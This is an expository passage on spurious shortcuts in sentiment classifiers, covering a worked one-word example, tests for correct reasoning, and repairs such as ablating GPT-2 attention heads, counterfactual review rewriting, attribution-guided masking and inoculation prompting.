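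The SST-2 results look wrong. All five models have calibration errors between 0.44 and 0.47, although their F1 scores work out at about 90% to 95%. A two-class classifier is always at least 50% confident in the label it chooses, so errors that large would mean nearly all its correct answers had confidence close to 50%. More likely, the calculation used the probability of "positive" as the confidence for every text. A correct negative label with a 5% probability of positive would then count as a gap of about 90 points, and with half the texts negative, the average would be near 0.45. The example of the one-word classifier doesn't depend on these measurements, so it is the stronger reason not to treat good calibration as evidence of good reasons.

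### What "correct reasoning" can mean for a classifier

Nobody can observe a classifier's reasons directly, but developers can specify how its output should respond when a text changes. Elbouanani and colleagues' 2026 audit uses one such requirement: if the text already settles the correct label, changing the name should not change the prediction. That isn't enough by itself, since a classifier that gave every text the same output would meet it perfectly. The output also has to respond to the opinion. For film reviews, a workable definition could combine four requirements, all of which the constructed classifier with the weights for "dull" and "delightful" fails:

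| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The topic has no effect | Replace "criminals" with "chefs" | The logit rises by 1.1 |
| A reversed opinion reverses the label | Replace "dull" with "delightful" | The logit rises by 1.3, but the label stays negative for films about criminals |
| Accuracy is high in every group | Group the reviews by opinion and topic | Every favourable review of a film about criminals is wrong |
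| A text without an opinion gets no confident label | Run "A film about criminals" | The probability of negative is 0.75 |

The comparison of the two shifts is revealing. Changing the topic moves the output almost as much as turning a complaint into praise.

Before anyone can run these tests, annotators have to agree that a swap leaves the opinion unchanged, which rules out sentences like "The producers are criminals". Passing is evidence only about words and texts similar to the ones in the test. Meeting the requirements can also lower ordinary accuracy, as it did when Wang and Culotta removed suspicious words from their classifier.

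Developers also have to decide how much change in the output to allow, since hardly any neural network will give exactly the same output for two different texts. A limit on the change in the logit, such as 0.2, is stricter than a rule that the label must stay the same. Replacing "criminals" with "chefs" in "A dull film about criminals" would pass the label rule, because the prediction stays negative. It would fail the logit limit, because the probability of negative falls from 0.82 to 0.60.

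## Changing the model or its training data

The constructed classifier, with weights of −1.1 for "criminals", −0.4 for "dull" and +0.9 for "delightful", labels "A delightful film about criminals" as negative. Setting the weight of "criminals" to zero raises that review's logit from −0.2 to +0.9 and corrects the label, and the other three short reviews keep their correct labels. The repair is also a test of the diagnosis, because removing the word's weight should remove the error if that weight caused it.

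A neural network has no single weight for "criminals" to delete, so researchers have switched off parts of the network, rewritten training reviews, penalised high token scores and changed the instructions in a language model's prompt. Any of these changes could improve a classifier for reasons unrelated to the suspected word, such as extra training data. A successful repair is therefore good evidence about the cause only if it helps more than a similar change that does not target the word's suspected link to sentiment.

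### Finding the parts of a network that respond to a name

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a more realistic shortcut than "zeroa". They took two-sentence excerpts from IMDB reviews, used software to find actors' names, and replaced some of them with one of two chosen actors' names. The name they call "good" went only into positive reviews, and the one they call "bad" only into negative ones. The two names appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, or roughly 75, which is close to the 80 reviews that contain "criminals" in the constructed corpus.

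They trained GPT-2 on these reviews and tested it on about 10,000 others, each with its original name and with both planted names. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over four training runs:

| Opinion in the review | "Good" actor | Original name | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every review with a misleading name. Names also caused errors when they sometimes occurred with the other label, as the word "criminals" does.

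The researchers used path patching to find out which parts of GPT-2 were responsible. Each layer of GPT-2 contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The researchers ran the model on a positive review with the "bad" name, then on the same review with a random name of the same gender and number of tokens. They then repeated the first run but replaced one component's output with its output from the second run. If this changed the logits a lot, that component was passing on the influence of the name.

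A few attention heads mattered most across 200 reviews, chiefly head 2 in layer 11. Eshuijs and colleagues call them label heads because their output directly changes the predicted label. A second round of patching showed that these heads depended on feed-forward blocks, especially the one in the first layer.

As a check, they ran reviews with a random name and inserted only the signals that the "bad" name had produced along this route. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the "bad" name was in the text. The route therefore accounts for a little over half of the name's effect in positive reviews and about two thirds in negative ones. The rest must travel through other parts of the network.

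Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model commits to a label before it has processed the complete review. The label heads act at the end of the prompt, when the whole review is available. But GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so what it stores at the position of the name can depend only on the name and the words before it. Later praise for the actor's performance can't change what the label heads read from that position.

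### Scoring tokens through the heads

The same analysis gave them a new attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution. It starts by measuring how far each head's output moves the logit for one label relative to the other, and keeps only the heads that move it by more than a set threshold. For each token, it then calculates what a head would contribute if it copied information from that token alone, and multiplies this by the share of its attention that the head actually gives to the token. The token's score is the sum over the selected heads:

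score of token i = Σ A_i × LD(x_i W)

Here A_i is the head's attention to token i, x_i is the token's vector as it enters the layer, and W is the matrix that turns this vector into the head's contribution. LD converts the contribution into a difference between the two logits.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that a head gives 60% of its attention to "criminals" and 30% to "film". Copying only from "criminals" would lower the logit by 3.0, and copying only from "film" would lower it by 0.1. Multiplying these effects by the attention weights gives scores of −1.8 and −0.03. Attention alone would make "film" look half as important as "criminals".

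Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether their method's scores could separate two versions of 1,000 positive reviews, one with the "bad" name and one with a random name. Their method and LIME separated them better than integrated gradients did. Their method also left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, relative to the spread within each, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. Their method needs one run of the model per text, while LIME needs 3,000.

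This test is useful because it compares a name the model relies on with one it doesn't. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with images, the heat maps often failed that comparison. But Eshuijs and colleagues scored only names they had already picked out, so the result doesn't show how often the planted name would rank first if every word in the review were scored.

A token's score also reflects what the model has processed up to that point more than the word itself. In the rating "4/10", "10" gets a high score because the model can't determine the rating until it reaches the second number. A full stop could likewise get a high score if the model had combined the meaning of the whole sentence there. A developer who saw a high score on "criminals" would have to check whether it came from the word or from the text before it.

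### What happens without those heads

Eshuijs and colleagues then switched the label heads off, with these results:

| Test reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original name | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive, "bad" actor | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Positive, "good" actor | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Negative, original name | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative, "good" actor | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| Negative, "bad" actor | 88.7% | 74.8% |

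The average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6. Accuracy also fell on reviews where the name had pointed to the right label, as expected if the model had been using the name to get some of them right. On reviews with their original names, accuracy changed by less than one point. General damage to the network would have lowered accuracy on those reviews too, so the result is good evidence that the shortcut depended on the heads.

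The repair is incomplete, since the "good" name still lowers accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points. Eshuijs and colleagues used the "bad" name to identify the heads, so the effect of the "good" name may partly depend on other heads. They also warn that later heads can compensate for those that a developer switches off.

The sentiment of "criminals" could be harder to remove this way, since GPT-2 may have learned the word's unpleasant associations before it was trained on any reviews. The attention heads that pass on those associations might also be needed to classify sentences like "The producers are criminals".

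### Rewriting reviews to reverse the opinion

A different approach is to break the link in the training data. In the one-word model, "criminals" and "dreadful" both get a weight of −1.10 if each occurs in 60 negative and 20 positive reviews. Suppose that an editor rewrites all 80 reviews containing "criminals" so that each expresses the opposite opinion, and changes nothing else. The editor has no reason to touch "criminals", so the word now occurs in 80 negative and 80 positive reviews:

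160p − 80 = 0, so p = 0.5 and θ = 0

"Dreadful" keeps its negative weight because an editor who makes a harsh review favourable has to remove or negate the word. The editors thus identify which words express the opinion, information that the original counts lacked.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,500 IMDB reviews so that the opposite sentiment label became correct. Workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "thoroughly captivating" to "thoroughly mind numbing". Each rewrite took about five minutes. The final data had 1,707 reviews for training and 488 for testing, each paired with its rewrite.

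The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers on original and rewritten test reviews, in that order. The support vector machine (SVM) is a word-count classifier.

| Training reviews | SVM | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
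| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |

The rewritten test reviews are hard for any classifier that relies on words the editors left alone, because a word that appeared with complaints in the original review may now appear with praise. The SVM trained only on original reviews classified 51.0% of the rewritten ones correctly, little better than guessing. Training on both kinds raised its accuracy to 87.3%. Doubling the number of original reviews raised it only to 54.3%, so extra data can't explain the improvement.

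The SVM's weights are also consistent with this diagnosis. After training on original reviews alone, it had large negative weights for "horror", "script" and "minutes", and large positive ones for "romantic" and "lives". These words also had large weights after training on rewritten reviews alone, presumably with the opposite signs, because the editors had reversed the labels but left the words in place. After training on both sets, the opposite associations cancelled out and the words no longer predicted sentiment. "Horror" is a topical word like "criminals", and its weight disappeared even though no one had identified it as a possible shortcut.

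BERT was much less affected to begin with, losing only 5.2 points on the rewritten reviews. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pre-training had exposed it to texts in which the spurious patterns did not hold.

The rewritten reviews also reflect their editors' writing habits. BERT could tell an original review from a rewritten one 77.3% of the time, so some of the improvement on rewritten test reviews may come from learning the editors' style. Text from other websites is a fairer test. The researchers used Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets to compare classifiers trained on a mix of original and rewritten reviews with classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews. The mixed training data gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy, for example, rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

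With the amount of data held equal, BERT's accuracy on original reviews was slightly lower, at 88.5% instead of 90.2%. Chance could produce a difference of that size with 488 test reviews. When the researchers added the rewrites to a training set of 19,000 original reviews, BERT's accuracy stayed at 93.2% on original reviews and rose from 88.3% to 93.9% on rewritten ones.

The SVM gained less in that larger set, reaching 76.2% on rewritten reviews. This may be because too few of the reviews containing any given word were rewritten. If an editor rewrites only 8 of the 80 reviews with "criminals", 6 negative and 2 positive, the word ends up in 62 negative and 26 positive reviews. Its weight is then ln(26/62) = −0.87, not much weaker than the original −1.10. A developer who suspects a particular word would do better to have all the reviews that contain it rewritten than a random tenth of the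 whole set.

### Where rewriting falls short

The method relies on editors changing every word that expresses the opinion, but they don't always do this. One worker in Kaushik and colleagues' study made a favourable review sarcastic by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and adding "who are they kidding?" Both words of praise then occur in a positive and a negative version, as "criminals" does, so a word-count classifier learns to ignore them.

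*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) analyses this problem in a linear model. If editors change all the genuine cues, training on the original and edited texts together gives exactly the model that ignores the shortcut. If they change only some, the model can't distinguish the unedited ones from shortcuts. In an idealised case where the shortcut is as strong as all the genuine cues combined, adding the edited texts makes the model worse unless the edited cues carry at least about 77% of the genuine signal.

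Their experiments used other tasks, mainly judging whether one sentence follows from another. They grouped the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. A model trained on inserted words scored 79.3% on test pairs made by inserting words, but 67.8% on pairs made by replacing words and 55.0% on pairs made by changing a negation. A model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 74.9%, 75.2% and 69.3% respectively. With the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different dataset rose as they included more types of edit.

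Rewriting can also strengthen a shortcut. Editors in that task often produced a contradiction by adding a word like "not", which strengthened the existing link between negation and contradiction. On pairs designed to expose that shortcut, accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary data and 49.6% after training on rewritten data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also reports that rewritten pairs helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones.

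The results for sentiment are more favourable, probably because editors can usually see which words express praise or complaint. The gains may still be smaller for stronger models. In Joshi and He's comparison on a different dataset, training on rewritten pairs instead of ordinary ones barely changed BERT's accuracy but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa's longer pre-training may already have taught it most of what the edits could add.

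Looser instructions can produce more varied edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews more freely to reverse their sentiment, instead of making the smallest possible change. In some settings, training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than training on the human rewrites did. But a freer rewrite may drop "criminals" along with the complaint, and then it no longer helps balance how often the word appears in positive and negative reviews.

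### Penalising the highest scores

Attribution scores can also guide the training itself. Harkare and colleagues, who found that RoBERTa's highest scores on tweets often went to user names and numbers, call their method Attribution-Guided Masking. During training, it computes a score a_i for each token by multiplying the gradient of the loss by the token's vector in the last layer. It flags every token whose score, ignoring the sign, is above the 75th percentile for that text, and adds a penalty:

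total loss = classification loss + 0.1 × (average of a_i² over the flagged tokens)

An optional second part replaces the flagged tokens with other plausible words and trains the model to represent both versions alike. Adding this part did not change the average result on the hardest test.

The rule does not distinguish topical words from sentiment words. In "A boring film about criminals", a quarter of the tokens is roughly one. If "boring" has a score of −3 and "criminals" −1.10, the method penalises "boring" but not "criminals". Such a penalty could even make the problem worse. Like the ridge penalty, it squares the scores, so the model can lower it by moving some weight from "boring" to words that often appear with it.

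The damage is limited because the gradient of the loss contains the prediction error p − y, so the scores shrink when the model is already right. The penalty on the same token is about a hundred times smaller when the error is 0.05 than when it is 0.5. Late in training, "excellent" in a plainly favourable review will therefore receive almost no penalty, while "criminals" in a favourable review that the model gets wrong may receive a large one.

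Harkare and colleagues trained on three of four kinds of text (film, product and hotel reviews, and tweets) and tested on the fourth. They measured the gap between the F1 score on the training kinds and on the new kind, averaged over eight runs. As a control, they applied the same method to randomly chosen tokens:

| New kind of text | Gap, highest-scoring tokens | Gap, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
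| Film reviews | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Product reviews | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Tweets | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The scores gave no clear advantage over random choice for reviews and a slight one, about two standard errors, for tweets. F1 still fell from 0.950 on reviews to 0.706 on tweets, so most of the problem remained. Three of the four competing methods had similar gaps, from 0.238 to 0.248. The best of them looks for rules that work equally well in every training domain, and its uncertainty range overlapped with that of Attribution-Guided Masking.

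The gap for ordinary RoBERTa, 0.271, is not a baseline that shows how much the penalty contributed, because it averages models trained on one kind of text each, while the others were trained on three. The gap is also an imperfect measure. On product reviews, the model did better on the new texts than on the kinds it was trained on, but this still counts as a failure of 0.021.

Harkare and colleagues also show that the scores of user names and slang fell after training. This is weak evidence that the model stopped using them, because the training penalised those scores. A model can learn to produce low scores in the last layer while still using the words in earlier layers. Swapping the user names and checking whether the label changes would be a better test.

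### Naming the shortcut in the training prompt

With a language model, developers can describe the suspected link in words. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) instruct the model during training to use the shortcut, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

For the sentiment experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance were always rated 3 or 4, and all others 0, 1 or 2. Each review came with a list of the subjects it mentioned, which made the link between ambiance and rating easier to learn. One of the training instructions was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." In the test reviews, the link was reversed.

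Over at least ten training runs per instruction, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy the model lost by training on the skewed reviews. Even the worst of the six instructions did substantially better than training the model normally and warning it at test time that any review can have any rating. The method also beat the alternatives in another experiment, where the skewed subject was food and the lists of subjects were missing.

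The explanation resembles the one for gradient starvation. Training changes a model only as far as its predictions are wrong. If the instruction already makes the model rate ambiance reviews higher, the skewed labels cause smaller errors and the model has less reason to learn the link. Wichers and colleagues express this as

change in reliance = k × (R_data − R_prompt),

where R_data is the reliance that the training labels reward, R_prompt is the reliance that the instruction produces before training, and k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the labels reward a weight of −1.10 for "criminals" and the instruction alone already produces −0.90. With k = 1, training then adds only −0.20 to the weight that applies without the instruction.

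The formula predicts that an instruction will protect better if it makes the model rely more on the shortcut before training. For restaurant reviews, the correlation between this reliance and the protection was 0.90. Developers can therefore compare candidate instructions without training a model for each.

Another possible explanation is that a model ties everything it learns to a fixed sentence in the training prompts, and then shows less of it when the sentence is removed. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven other experiments of this kind and finds that irrelevant sentences sometimes suppressed the unwanted behaviour too, and sometimes the desired behaviour along with it. In the sentiment experiment, which was not among the seven, control instructions that linked high ratings to food or shoe size worked much less well than those that named ambiance.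 The meaning of the instruction must therefore have mattered, though a fixed sentence could still account for part of the effect.

The trained model also relied more on ambiance when the researchers put the instruction back at test time. The method therefore leaves a link that the instruction can bring back, while switching off heads or balancing the training data is meant to remove it.

### Teaching a model to ignore a topic on request

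In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024) train language models to follow instructions about which features to use. The correct answer in training depends on the instruction. For a favourable review that mentions criminals, it would be:

| Instruction | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| None | Positive |
| Focus on the opinion | Positive |
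| Ignore the topic | Positive |
| Focus on the topic | Negative |

The last row teaches the model to separate topic from opinion, though it may look like training the model to make mistakes. A model that could not tell the two apart could not give different answers to the same review.

In the controlled experiments, which included sentiment analysis, Lamb and colleagues made the spurious feature independent of the correct label. With two labels, each value of the feature occurs with each label 50% of the time, whereas "criminals" occurs with the negative label 75% of the time. They then varied how often the feature occurred with each label in the test data. They report that the models followed the instructions despite these changes, and also when an instruction named a feature that had not appeared in training instructions.

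Because the training data no longer contain the link, a classifier trained on the same balanced reviews without instructions would also be unlikely to learn a shortcut. Good results in these experiments therefore can't show that the instructions alone would prevent one. Lamb and colleagues also report good results on more realistic data, in which the features were not fully independent. The method still requires someone to name the feature and record its value for every training text.

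### Gains on the hardest texts and losses on ordinary ones

The experiments use different models and measures, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are comparable:

| Repair | Hardest texts | Ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| Label heads off, compared with on | Negative reviews with the "good" name: 31.6% to 61.8% | Reviews with original names: 77.5% to 77.7% |
| BERT trained on both kinds of review, compared with 3,400 original ones | Rewritten reviews: 86.1% to 95.1% | Original reviews: 90.2% to 88.5% |
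| Penalty on the highest scores, compared with random tokens | Gap on tweets: 0.261 to 0.244 | F1 of 0.950, against 0.945 to 0.954 for four other methods |

Only the first row gives worst-group accuracy in the strict sense, for a single combination of label and name. Wichers and colleagues' main measure covers only reviews in which the link is reversed, so it shows the gain on hard texts but not any loss on ordinary ones.

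None of these repairs reduced accuracy much on ordinary texts. By contrast, deleting suspicious words from Wang and Culotta's classifier made it clearly less accurate on reviews where those words had indicated the correct label. Their classifier could use only the words themselves, while BERT and GPT-2 can presumably use other evidence in the sentence. The planted names were also so rare that accuracy on ordinary texts depended very little on them.

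Rewriting reviews gives the most direct support for the idea that topical words cause errors in ordinary reviews, because the words and their links to the labels were real and the control had the same amount of data. It is also manageable for a single word: at five minutes each, one person could rewrite the 80 reviews containing "criminals" in less than seven hours. The developer could then retrain the classifier and score "The documentary follows two criminals who moved to Spain" again. If the probability of negative stayed near 0.88, the training reviews were probably not the main source of the error, and the developer would have to look at the word's associations from pre-training or at how the classifier treats any sentence without praise.
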